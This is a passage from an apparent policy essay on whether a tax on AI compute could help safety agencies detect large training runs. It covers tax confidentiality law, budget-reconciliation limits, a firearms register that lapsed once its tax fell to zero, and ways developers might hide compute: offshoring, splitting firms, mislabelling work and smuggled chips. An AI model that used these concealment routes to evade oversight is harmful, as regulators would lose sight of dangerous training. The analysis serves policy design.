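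The auditor might not learn which model used the compute. A tax on operations could lead the auditor to ask about the model's size and training text, but a tax on chip-hours would not. The auditor would ask about purpose mainly where it changed the tax owed, for example if the company claimed an exemption for academic research. The auditor would then ask for evidence that the work was research, but would have no reason to ask whether it was dangerous.

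Tax inspectors also lack the training to answer that question. They are good at tracing who owns a company, valuing deals between its subsidiaries and noticing missing records. A safety body needs people who can find out what a model can do, for instance by setting it hacking problems or having biologists judge its advice about viruses. Both jobs need engineers who can read a data centre's logs. The IRS already employs engineers for complicated audits, so it would not start from nothing, but passing a model to specialists for testing would be a new step that tax law does not otherwise require.

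The timing of tax audits is an even worse fit. If the example run started on January 1, 2027, it would finish on April 10. American excise returns are usually quarterly and due a month after the quarter ends, so the first return covering part of the run would be due at the end of April. The run would appear on an annual corporate return in April 2028, or in October with an extension. The IRS then generally has three years to demand more tax, and hard cases take much longer. In October 2023, Microsoft disclosed that the IRS was seeking $28.9 billion for the tax years 2004 to 2013. An AI model is usually obsolete within a year or two, and any harm it could do would probably have happened before an auditor examined the return.

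Monthly reports from compute providers, like those from fuel terminals, would be far quicker. The report for January would show 74 million chip-hours, enough for about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If it were due in mid-February and the law let a safety agency see it, the agency would have almost eight weeks to contact the developer before training ended.

The agency would be acting on unaudited figures. The audit would come later, and its purpose would be to discourage companies from filing false reports. *Governing Through the Cloud* also points out that good records help investigators trace a model back to whoever built it after an accident. An audit that finishes three years late could still be useful for that, provided the company had to keep its logs for as long as its tax records.

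## Who may see tax records, and how far a tax may regulate

Monthly reports from compute providers could alert a safety agency to a large training run weeks before it ended, but the IRS could not normally share them with the agency. Congress would have to permit this, and write the tax so that its reporting duties hold up in court and comply with the Senate's rules. A firearms register that depended on a tax recently lost much of its force because Congress cut the tax to zero.

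### What tax secrecy covers

Section 6103 of the U.S. tax code, *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, makes tax returns and "return information" confidential unless the code itself allows their release. Congress gave the rule its present form in 1976, after President Nixon's staff had tried to use tax records against his opponents. Return information includes almost anything the IRS receives or prepares while working out whether someone owes tax, even the fact that an audit is under way. Under a compute tax, an inspector's notes on a data centre and a compute provider's report on its customers would be as confidential as the developer's return.

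Wilfully revealing tax records without authorization is a crime under the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized disclosure of information*, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor, received that sentence in 2024 for giving journalists the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people.

Section 6103 has dozens of exceptions, most of them narrow. State tax departments can see federal returns to enforce their own taxes, the Census Bureau gets some data for statistics, and the chairs of the congressional tax committees can ask for any return. Investigators of ordinary crimes need a judge's order to see what a taxpayer told the IRS, but a written request can be enough for information that came from someone else. The IRS may also warn law enforcement if it learns of an imminent danger of death or injury.

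None of these exceptions suits CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department and tests models but does not investigate crimes. Training a large model is not a crime, so there would usually be no criminal investigation to justify sharing the records. The emergency exception might apply if an auditor found a plan to release a virus, but not if the auditor learned only that a company had started a big training run. The IRS may share records with contractors, so it could hire CAISI's engineers to help with an audit, but they could use what they saw only for tax purposes.

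A developer could consent to the release of its own records. The government might offer something the developer wants, such as a public contract, in exchange for consent, although a company with something to hide could refuse.

Who may see the records also depends on where the tax sits in the tax code. Any federal agency may see records of the taxes on alcohol, tobacco and firearms if its official duties require them, because Congress wrote a special exception for subtitle E, the part of the code that contains those taxes. A compute tax placed there would fall under the same exception. But CAISI would have to show that its duties required the records, and any other agency that showed the same could see them too, including some that have nothing to do with AI safety. An exception written specifically for AI oversight would be clearer and narrower.

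Section 18 of Britain's Commissioners for Revenue and Customs Act 2005 similarly forbids officials of the tax authority, HMRC, to disclose what they learn in their work. Unlawfully revealing information about an identifiable taxpayer can bring up to two years in prison. In 2016 the UK Supreme Court ruled that one of HMRC's most senior officials had broken the rule by discussing a promoter of film investment schemes off the record with two journalists.

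The British exceptions are more flexible. HMRC's commissioners may give information to a person with public functions relating to public safety or public health if they think it is in the public interest. The AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, might qualify. But the commissioners could refuse, so the Institute could not count on getting monthly reports unless Parliament required HMRC to share them.

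### The immigration cases

The fullest recent test of section 6103 involves immigration enforcement rather than AI. In 2025 the IRS agreed to share information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for criminal investigations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), ICE then asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289.

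The exception the two agencies relied on requires the request to include the taxpayer's name and address. Even when an agency is trying to learn an address, this makes it show that it already knows something about the person. For about 90% of the matches, IRS software compared only names and taxpayer numbers. It accepted any address field containing a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postcode. According to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*, the district court remarked that an address like "Don't Care 12345" would have worked. The IRS has since admitted that it answered some incomplete requests, which it estimates at less than 5% of the total.

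In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington declined to block the agreement itself, because the statute lets the IRS release addresses in answer to a proper request, even for large numbers of people. On September 8 it upheld an order blocking the procedure the IRS had used. The requests did not have to contain an address, and the IRS had not limited the information to officials "personally and directly engaged" in a criminal case. The government had told the lower court that a single ICE employee received all roughly 47,000 answers.

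A court in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already has. The government appealed, and at a hearing on October 7 the appeals judges repeatedly suggested that the government's argument could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

Both Washington rulings depended on the exact wording of the exception. A clause letting CAISI see compute tax records "for safety purposes" would invite the same kind of lawsuit. The existing exception is also written for investigators who ask about a particular person, whereas a safety body would want a regular list of every large chip user, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Congress would have to authorise that kind of transfer explicitly.

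### What a sharing clause would need

The clause should name the office that receives the records and require a log of every employee who opens them. It should state if analysts rather than investigators will read them. It should also forbid the office from sharing them, since the Washington court objected to a procedure that let information reach people who weren't working on a case.

The clause should also list the permitted uses. Two uses would cover most of what a safety body needs: finding developers who may owe duties under an AI safety law, and deciding which of them to contact about testing. It could rule out using the records to set the terms of a government contract or to enforce immigration law.

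The safety body would need only the developer's name, the compute provider, the site, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours from each return. Prices and profits could stay with the IRS. Congress could exclude small customers by setting a threshold of about 6.9 million chip-hours, enough for a training run at the EU's threshold. A running total for the past year would work better than a monthly limit, which a developer could stay under by spreading such a run over two months.

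Agencies that receive tax data must generally record each request, store the data securely, restrict access to it, and return or destroy it when they are done. Security for compute tax data would have to be at least as strict, because a list of which companies have the most chips, and where, would interest foreign spies as well as competitors. This security would also be a real expense for CAISI, which has a small budget.

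Congress could avoid some of these problems by having the IRS release only totals. Section 6103 does not protect data that cannot be linked to a particular taxpayer, so the IRS could publish the country's total chip-hours without any new exception. But there are few large developers, and if two of them account for most of a published figure, each can closely estimate the other's chip-hours by subtracting its own. The IRS would have to merge categories until nobody could do this, and the merged figures would show how fast computing was growing but not which developers to contact about it. It would make sense to publish yearly totals and give each taxpayer's monthly records to a few officials.

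Tax secrecy applies only to the copy that the IRS holds. If a separate law told compute providers to send the same report to CAISI, that second copy would not be return information, so section 6103 would not restrict it. This would be simpler than any sharing clause, but Congress would have to pass the kind of direct reporting law that a compute tax might have made unnecessary.

### Would sharing make returns less honest?

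Tax authorities depend on people disclosing things they could have kept quiet about. Nina Olson runs the Center for Taxpayer Rights, which brought one of the immigration cases. In FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, she argues that trust in the tax system depends on protecting taxpayers' information. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation were also wary of adding exceptions to taxpayer confidentiality, and in a study after the IRS reform act of 1998 they recommended repealing some existing ones.

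The Budget Lab at Yale forecast in 2025 that sharing addresses with ICE could cost the government roughly $300 billion in tax revenue over ten years, with a wide range around that figure. The forecast depends on assumptions about how many immigrants would stop filing or move to cash work. No one seems to have published a count yet of how filing changed after the disclosures, so the claim that they damaged compliance is plausible but unproven.

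Evidence from countries that published tax records is mixed. Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen (2015) found that business owners in Norway reported about 3% more income once anyone could look up their tax records online, presumably because they worried that neighbours would notice a false figure. In Japan, which for decades published the names of high earners and profitable companies, Hasegawa, Hoopes and colleagues (2013) found that some taxpayers just above the threshold under-reported to stay off the list. A sharing clause with a threshold could have a similar effect on developers close to it. But both studies concern public release. A confidential transfer to one agency would probably have weaker effects either way.

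Unlike an immigrant worker who fears deportation, an AI developer can hardly stop filing, and its compute provider would report the chip-hours anyway. Sharing tax records is more likely to make developers less frank in answers that nobody else can check. A company might explain its internal use of chips openly to an IRS engineer if the explanation would stay at the IRS, but have a lawyer draft the same answer if a safety body would read it. This is a reason to share the providers' reports but not the audit interviews.

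### When a tax is really a penalty

Many taxes are meant to change behaviour, and American courts mostly allow this. In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on shipping goods made with child labour. Congress responded with a 10% tax on the yearly profits of factories and mines that employed children below certain ages. Drexel Furniture, a company in North Carolina, paid $6,312.79 because it had employed a boy under 14, then sued for a refund.

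In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Court agreed that the charge was a penalty, not a tax. A company owed the full 10% whether it had employed one child for a day or 500 for a year. It owed nothing if it had not known the child's age, and such knowledge matters for punishment but not normally for tax. Labor Department inspectors, as well as tax officials, could enter the factory.

Fifteen years later the Court was more lenient. In *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937), a firearms dealer argued that the real purpose of a $200 yearly tax on dealers was to suppress the trade. The Court replied that every tax discourages something and that it would not look into Congress's motives if the tax raised some money. Twenty-seven dealers paid the tax in 1934, for a total of only $5,400.

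In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold a charge on people without health insurance as a tax, although Congress had called it a penalty. The charge was never more than the cost of insurance, the IRS collected it in the ordinary way, and people who paid it had done nothing unlawful. The Court also said that the taxing power goes no further than making someone pay money to the Treasury. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied that limit to a ban on distilling spirits at home, according to Buckeye Firearms Association's *How Fifth Circuit panel's home distillery opinion could help NFA challenges*. The ban dates from the same 1868 law that let excise officers hold the keys to American distilleries. The court ruled that Congress could tax home distilling but could not use the taxing power to prohibit it.

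A flat charge on chip-hours would easily pass these tests, even if some of its supporters mainly wanted to slow AI development. A charge that took a fifth of a developer's profits for knowingly skipping a safety test, and that CAISI inspectors enforced, would look much more like the child labour tax. The distinction matters less than it did in 1922, because courts now let Congress directly regulate most business between states, and renting chips over the internet is clearly such business. A careful drafter would therefore cite both the taxing power and the power over interstate commerce in the statute as the basis for the reporting duties.

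### The firearms register

The National Firearms Act of 1934 relied on the taxing power alone. Congress wanted to restrict gangsters' weapons but accepted that it could not ban them outright, according to *Power to Tax* (2025), a critical history of the Act. It followed the model of the Harrison Act, which had controlled narcotics through a tax. The 1934 Act put a $200 tax, about the price of a new Thompson submachine gun, on making or transferring a machine gun, a short-barrelled rifle or shotgun, or a silencer.

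To make one of these weapons, a person applies to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). When the ATF approves the application, it enters the weapon in a national register under the applicant's name. Transfers work in much the same way. The government learns who has which weapon because it has to approve each taxed transaction, which is what we would expect if the strong claim for a compute tax is right.

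The original Act also required people who already held an unregistered weapon to register it. Most of them had broken the law by acquiring the weapon, so registering it amounted to a confession, and the authorities could give the details to prosecutors. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish someone for failing to register if the person properly claimed the constitutional right against self-incrimination.

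Congress amended the Act later that year. It placed the duty to register on people who lawfully make, import or transfer weapons. It also barred prosecutors from using registration information as evidence against the person who supplied it, for any offence committed before or at the time of filing. They could still use it to prosecute a false statement. The Court upheld the new version in 1971.

Companies have no right against self-incrimination, so *Haynes* would help few AI developers. Congress might still want to copy the limit. A developer that had missed a deadline under an AI safety law might understate its chip-hours to hide this. It would have less reason to do so if its tax return could not be used against it. But the government would also lose good evidence against a company that had hidden a dangerous model.

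### What happened when the tax fell to zero

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to take silencers and short-barrelled guns out of the Act. *Federal Judge Strikes Down NFA Registration for Suppressors and SBRs* recounts that this provision was dropped, but the bill still cut the tax on making or transferring these weapons to zero from January 1, 2026. Machine guns and explosive weapons such as grenades still carried the $200 tax. Buyers of silencers still had to send in fingerprints and photographs and wait for approval.

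Gun rights groups sued, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Silencer Shop Foundation v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives* records that 15 states joined them. Judge James Wesley Hendrix in Texas ruled in their favour on August 5, 2026. Texas Policy Research's *Federal Court Strikes Down Key National Firearms Act Restrictions* explains that the Supreme Court had accepted the Act's rules in 1937 because they helped to collect revenue, but the judge wrote that at a rate of zero "there is simply no revenue to be had."

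The Justice Department had defended registration on two other grounds. It argued that the register helped to enforce the yearly occupational tax that manufacturers and dealers still pay, and it relied on Congress's power over interstate commerce. The judge rejected both arguments, according to a letter from Republican lawmakers that the Office of Senator Daines (2026) published. One reason, as the Cato Institute (2026) summarises it, was that the government cannot justify a statute afterwards by a power that Congress never invoked. This reasoning is open to doubt, because the Supreme Court said in 1948 that a law's validity does not depend on which power Congress claims to be using, and in *NFIB* it upheld as a tax something that Congress had called a penalty.

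No higher court reviewed the ruling because the Justice Department chose not to appeal (Krebs, 2026, *Not Seeking 'Revenge,' DOJ Lets Current Over the Counter Suppressor Sales Go*). The judge had limited his order to the plaintiffs and those closely associated with them. But on October 9 the department announced that it would stop enforcing registration of the untaxed weapons nationwide, according to *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (Durkin Richer, 2026). Owners can still register them. *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026), written for a gun control group, calls the move unprecedented.

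The statute has not changed, so a later administration could enforce it again, as the Republican lawmakers pointed out when they asked the department to write its position into formal regulations. Courts elsewhere could also disagree with the Texas judge. Diaz (2026), in *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision*, describes two more lawsuits, in Missouri and Kentucky, where the department had defended the Act. For now, a register that had lasted more than 90 years has become voluntary for most of the weapons it covers, just over nine months after the tax rate changed.

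This is a serious problem for the argument that a tax makes AI reporting hard to undo. A future Congress could set the rate on chip-hours to zero, and a court might then strike down the metering and reporting requirements. A very low rate would avoid this. One cent per chip-hour would raise $2.4 million from the example run, far more than the dealers' tax raised in 1934. But a later Congress could still cut that rate to zero. Congress would protect the reporting duties better by giving them their own basis in the commerce power from the start and stating that they continue whatever the tax rate.

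Exemptions carry a smaller version of the same risk. If a law exempted academic research from the tax but still required universities to report their chip-hours, the universities could argue that the reports did not help raise revenue. The government could answer that it needs the reports to check who qualifies. Its case would be stronger if universities paid the tax first and then claimed a refund, as buyers of heating fuel sometimes do, because the reports would then clearly support claims for money.

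### What the Senate can pass by simple majority

Faivre and Cen see access to budget reconciliation as one of the main advantages of taxing AI. The process begins when both chambers adopt a budget resolution with instructions for certain committees to change taxes or spending by set amounts. The Senate limits debate on the resulting bill to 20 hours, so opponents cannot filibuster it.

The Senate adopted the Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, in 1985 to stop the majority from filling such a bill with provisions that have little to do with the budget. Any senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other purposes. The Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether the objection is valid. If it is, the provision comes out unless 60 senators vote to keep it, and the rest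 of the bill goes ahead.

Silencers stayed in the National Firearms Act because of the Byrd rule. The parliamentarian advised in June 2025 that removing them would break the rule, so the bill's supporters cut the tax on them to zero instead. Congress had similarly used reconciliation in 2017 to cut the charge for lacking health insurance to zero while keeping the legal requirement to have it. An appeals court then held that the requirement was unconstitutional without a tax behind it, but the Supreme Court threw out the case in 2021 because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

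If ending a register has too little to do with the budget to pass through reconciliation, the same might be true of creating one. A drafter would have to show that each reporting duty helps to collect the tax, which is possible. In 2021 a reconciliation act lowered the yearly threshold at which payment companies such as PayPal must report their customers' sales to the IRS from $20,000 to $600. Congress's estimators expected this to raise about $8 billion over ten years, because people pay more tax on income that someone else has reported. The IRS then delayed the change several times, and Congress restored the old threshold in the 2025 reconciliation act.

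Judging by these precedents, the parts of a compute tax bill would face different risks:

| Provision | Effect on the budget | Risk under the Byrd rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's return of chip-hours | Determines the tax owed | Low |
| Compute provider's monthly report | Helps the IRS catch underpayment | Low, if estimators expect it to raise money |
| Chip types and site addresses on that report | Help auditors check the chip-hours | Moderate |
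| Money for CAISI | Increases spending | Moderate, because the right committee must propose it |
| Results of safety tests | None | High |
| Release of the reports to CAISI | Little or none | High |

Reconciliation acts have opened tax records to other agencies before, but for budgetary reasons. A 1990 act let the Department of Veterans Affairs check applicants' incomes against tax data, which saved money on benefits. Giving CAISI a list of large training runs would not produce savings that estimators could easily count.

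The 2025 bill at one point included a ban on state AI laws. Its sponsors got the ban past the parliamentarian by making it a condition of federal broadband grants, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters of a sharing clause have no similar grant to attach it to, because the companies concerned would be paying the government.

The tax and its forms could therefore probably pass with a simple majority, while the clause letting a safety body read the forms would probably need 60 votes. A law requiring developers to report directly to CAISI would also need 60 votes, but the sharing clause might be easier to pass because it would be short and would put no new duty on companies already filing. Congress could add the clause to a bill that passes every year with bipartisan support, such as the defence authorisation act.

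## How a tax changes the incentive to hide compute

Tax records can help a safety body only if they are accurate, and a tax gives companies a new reason to falsify them. A developer that must report its chip-hours but pays no tax on them gains only secrecy by hiding some. If chip-hours are taxed, hiding some also saves money. Some legal ways of paying less tax would also hide compute from a safety body.

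### What hiding is worth

Economists usually analyse tax evasion as a gamble, following a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer who dislikes risk decides how much income to declare, knowing that the tax authority might investigate. In a simpler version, a company cares only about its average gain and decides whether to hide its whole tax bill.

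Let *T* be the tax owed, *p* the chance that the authority finds out, *f* the penalty as a fraction of the tax, and *K* the cost of concealment, such as keeping false records. An honest company pays *T*. A dishonest one pays nothing if it escapes and *T*(1 + *f*) if the authority catches it, so on average it pays *pT*(1 + *f*). Hiding is worthwhile when:

*T*[1 − *p*(1 + *f*)] > *K*

If the chance of detection is 30% and the penalty is 75%, the American rate for civil tax fraud, the part in square brackets is 1 − 0.3 × 1.75 = 0.475. The company then gains an average of 47.5 cents for every dollar of tax it hides, before the cost of concealment. The training run in the earlier example would owe $3.4 million under a 1-cent electricity tax and $48 million under a 10% tax on chip time. Hiding it would gain the developer about $1.6 million under the electricity tax and $22.8 million under the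 chip-time tax. If concealment cost $10 million, the developer would hide the run only under the chip-time tax.

Most people pay their taxes, even though this reasoning implies that most should cheat. *Why do people pay taxes* (2007) gives realistic audit probabilities of 1% to 3% and penalties of 0.5 to 2 times the tax, so a taxpayer gains on average at least 91 cents for every dollar of tax evaded. One likely reason people still pay is that tax authorities can catch evasion without an audit when someone else also reports the income. In a Danish experiment, Kleven and colleagues (2011) found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had reported, but a lot on income that only the taxpayer reported.

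The formula leaves out the personal risk to a large company's managers, who can go to prison for signing a false return while most of the savings go to shareholders. It also treats detection in 2030 the same as detection in 2027. That is nearly right for a tax authority, which can charge interest, but not for a safety body.

### Hiding from a reporting duty alone

A developer might hide a training run even without a tax, to keep its plans from competitors or to escape a safety law. Suppose secrecy about the run is worth $10 million and the fine for not reporting it is also $10 million. If the chance of detection is 30%, the developer gains an average of $4 million by hiding the run (0.7 × $10 million − 0.3 × $10 million). The chip-time tax raises this gain to $26.8 million.

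With larger fines, the tax would matter much less. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue, which is $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. A 30% chance of paying that fine costs the company $180 million on average, nearly eight times the tax it would save by hiding the run. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so the tax saved could easily exceed the fine.

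The incentive also grows with the size of the run. A developer would owe about $1.4 million on a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and would gain about $0.7 million, before costs, by hiding it. Few developers would be tempted by that amount. The tax mainly rewards hiding the largest runs, which are also the hardest to hide.

### Lawful and unlawful ways to pay less

Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which is lawful, from evasion, which is not. A company that avoids a tax risks no penalty, so it saves the whole bill. The company in the example would find it worthwhile to spend up to $48 million on a lawful way to escape the tax, but only up to $22.8 million on an unlawful one.

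All six of the responses below cost the government revenue, but they differ in how much they hide from a safety body.

| Response | Avoidance or evasion? | Does it also blind a safety body? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving compute abroad | Avoidance if the tax covers only domestic chips; evasion if the developer must report foreign use and doesn't | Yes, unless someone reports the foreign use |
| Running open-weight models instead of buying tokens | Avoidance if only sold tokens are taxable | Partly; a tax on chip-hours would still cover it |
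| Relabelling work as exempt | Avoidance if the work really qualifies; evasion if the description is false | Only about purpose |
| Splitting activity below a threshold | Avoidance if the law treats each company separately; evasion if the owner hides a connection that counts | Yes |
| Setting artificial prices between related firms | Avoidance within the range the law allows; evasion if the records are false | No, if the return also lists chip-hours |
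| Using unregistered chips | Evasion | Almost completely |

A 10% tax adds 20 cents to the price of a $2 chip-hour. For the example run, this costs as much as raising the price of electricity by 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is more than American factories pay for electricity on average. A developer would therefore have good reason to rent chips in a country without the tax, even if power there were somewhat more expensive. The 1-cent electricity tax is a much weaker reason to leave, because electricity prices often differ by more than that between sites.

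Nobody can move a finished data centre, but a developer that rents computing power can sign its next contract abroad. Training is easier to move than a chatbot service, because no customer is waiting for an answer. The tax could therefore drive training abroad, though it is the activity that a safety body most wants to see.

Export controls would preserve some of the information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the exporter must still report the transaction. If an American developer built a cluster in Malaysia,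 the department would have a record of the chips, though not of their use.

The same rule closes a legal gap. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that Chinese companies that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them abroad. Data centres that supply a significant volume of computing to such companies now need a licence. A tax that applied only to buying chips would leave a similar gap, because developers could rent from a foreign provider instead.

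A company can lawfully avoid a tax on sold tokens by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Suppose it buys $100 million of tokens a year and could do the same work itself for $105 million. A 10% tax raises the cost of buying to $110 million, so the company switches. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026), large firms are most able to do this. The switch removes the seller's record of what the company bought. It also removes the seller's monitoring, leaving nobody to refuse dangerous requests or close the company's account.

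Irwin and colleagues propose exempting business customers, which would remove most of this incentive because an exempt business saves no tax by switching. A tax on chip-hours would remove it too, since the company would owe tax whichever model its chips were running.

Companies may mislabel their work whenever the tax rate depends on what the chips are doing. The November export rule does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows each user, so Chinese customers have a reason to describe other work as a recommender system. A compute tax that exempted academic research would give developers a similar reason to call their work research. The tax return would still show who used the chips, where and how much, but the stated purpose would be less reliable than one from a company with no money at stake. If companies under-reported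 tokens, a safety body's figures for AI use would also be too low.

Artificial prices would harm oversight less. Irwin and colleagues note that digital companies already reduce their taxes by moving ownership of intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries. If a group priced its internal chip-hours at 50 cents instead of $2, as in the earlier example, an official who saw only the dollar total and assumed the market price would estimate a quarter of the true chip-hours. A tax return that also listed chip-hours would prevent this mistake, even if a dispute over the price lasted for years.

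### Staying below a threshold

A compute tax would probably exempt small users, and British VAT shows how companies respond to such an exemption. Businesses have to register for VAT once their sales over the past 12 months pass a threshold. Liu, Lockwood and colleagues (2021) studied the records of almost a million companies in *VAT Notches, Voluntary Registration, and Bunching* and found unusually many just below the threshold, which was then £85,000. The excess was about 1.4 times the number expected in a £1,000 band of sales. The researchers could not use the data to separate companies that really sold less from those that hid sales, and they found only suggestive evidence of under-reporting.

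On average, 43% of companies below the threshold had registered for VAT anyway, because a registered company can reclaim the VAT on its purchases. Registration is most attractive to companies whose customers are businesses that can reclaim the VAT they are charged. Among companies that Liu and colleagues thought unlikely to register voluntarily, the excess just below the threshold was about 0.5 in the industries that sold least to consumers and about 1.4 in those that sold most to them. A plain compute tax has no credit to reclaim, so developers below the threshold would have no reason to register.

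Companies have an especially strong reason to stay below a VAT threshold because crossing it means charging tax on all their later sales, not only those above the threshold. A compute tax could weaken this incentive by taxing only the compute above its threshold. Suppose it exempts developers that use less than 6.9 million chip-hours a year, enough for a training run at the EU's threshold. If developers above that limit owed tax on every chip-hour, the one that took them over it would add $1.4 million to their tax bill. If they owed tax only on the chip-hours above the limit, it would add 20 cents. Developers would then save almost nothing by stopping just short, although some might still do so to avoid filing reports.

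A large developer could also split its work among several companies. Kazuki Onji (2009) found that after Japan introduced VAT in 1989, more companies clustered just below the threshold for a favourable scheme, which is what we would expect if large firms were separately incorporating parts of their business. To keep each company under 6.9 million chip-hours, a developer would need about 35 companies for the example run and about ten for a run at California's threshold. The authority could stop this by adding together the chip-hours of related companies, but it would then have to find out who owned each one. Knowing the owners would also help a safety body.

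### Chips that nobody registered

The best evidence on how easily chips disappear comes from American restrictions on chip sales to China since 2022. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes Huang as saying that the computers came from "our customers' customers' customer". A chip register based only on the chip maker's sales records would therefore soon become inaccurate.

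Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips, had smuggled any. But Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect the shipments, and Nvidia stopped selling to it. In November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but its rule does not say any occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). According to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026), American and Singaporean investigations are continuing.

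The criminal cases give more specific detail, though much of it is still alleged. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes one in which prosecutors say a Houston warehouse removed Nvidia's markings and applied an invented brand name. In the Super Micro case, where inspectors allegedly saw dummy servers, the indictment describes a recording of people using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before an official inspection. One of them, the broker Willy Sun, signed a plea agreement in November, while a Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026) announced another case in October, over more than $300 million of servers that allegedly reached China through third countries with false paperwork.

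The sticker episode suggests that the random serial-number checks a compute audit would rely on could fail if inspectors read the numbers from the outside of a machine. Inspectors would need to read them electronically from working chips.

Smuggling on this scale could supply a large training run. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) puts the technology in the Super Micro case at $2.5 billion or more. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 50,000 chips, half as many as the example run used. But these chips were allegedly bound for China, where no American inspector could visit them. Hiding 50,000 chips in the United States would require a building with about 70 megawatts of power.

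A tax alone would also probably cause much less smuggling than the export controls have, because the motive would be weaker. An export ban lets smugglers charge a large premium to buyers who have no lawful source, whereas a tax of 20 cents an hour comes to about $1,750 a year for a chip that runs continuously. But a tax could make a register less complete in another way, because anyone in the country who already held illegally obtained chips could not register them without admitting it, a problem that owners of unregistered guns also faced in 1934.

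### Taxing use or taxing chips

According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, David Friedman objects that a token tax on American providers would in effect subsidise foreign ones, because American companies would buy their tokens abroad. Irwin and colleagues' proposed token tax avoids this because it is charged where the customer is, which would also give some of the revenue to countries without their own AI developers. Governments can collect such a tax from foreign sellers, as the EU has done with VAT on digital services since 2003.

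This protects the revenue but gives a safety body little information about training. Suppose an American developer trains a model on rented chips in Norway and sells it to customers in France. A French tax on use would reveal the sales to France after release, and a Norwegian tax on chips would reveal the training to Norway. The US government would see neither unless it required the developer to report its worldwide compute use.

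The government would also want foreign data centres to confirm those reports. In banking, a law that took effect in 2014 led foreign banks to report their American customers by imposing a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States to banks that refused. The government could similarly require foreign data centres that want American chips to report what American developers rent. The November rule already makes data centres check whether Chinese companies own or control their customers, so they collect some of the necessary information. But the pressure to report would come from export controls, which the government could use without a compute tax.

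Countries that tax American AI companies also risk retaliation. Several governments, mostly in Europe, introduced digital services taxes, which take a few percent of large online companies' revenue and fall mainly on American firms. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened tariffs on countries that refused to repeal them. In June 2025, Canada announced the repeal of its 3% tax two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and the day before the first payments were due. If a country dropped a token tax in the same way, its safety body would also stop receiving the returns, unless a separate law required companies to file them.

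Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries act together, and note that the EU passed its data protection law and the AI Act despite American opposition. This comparison is too optimistic because the EU passed both laws by majority vote, while its tax laws generally need every member's agreement. A few members blocked its proposed digital services tax in 2019. A tax on all chips within a country's borders, whoever owned or rented them, would at least be harder to describe as discrimination against American companies. It would also be more useful for oversight than a tax on token sales.

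### When detection is likely enough

Supporters of a compute tax can reply that a 30% chance of detection is too low an estimate for a run that needs 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts. The chip maker, the utility and the compute provider would all have records of it. If those records raised the chance of detection to 70%, hiding the run from the chip-time tax would cost the developer $10.8 million on average, before counting what it spent on concealment.

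With a 75% penalty, the tax makes hiding compute more attractive than a reporting duty alone would if the chance of detection is below 57% (1 ÷ 1.75), and less attractive if it is above that. In the earlier illustration with a $10 million fine, hiding the run at a 70% chance of detection loses $4 million on average without the tax and $14.8 million with it. Raising the penalty to twice the tax owed would lower the threshold to 33%.

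For a developer that rents from an independent domestic provider, the chance of being caught is probably well above the turning point, because the provider would have to file a false report too. The chance is lower for a developer that owns its data centre and keeps its own logs, although the chip invoices and electricity bill would still make it risky to hide a run as large as the one in the example. It could be very low for a small operator with few assets, like the shell companies in the diesel frauds or Kazakhstan's unregistered miners. It is also low for a modest run inside a very large company, where the missing chip-hours might look like ordinary idle time.

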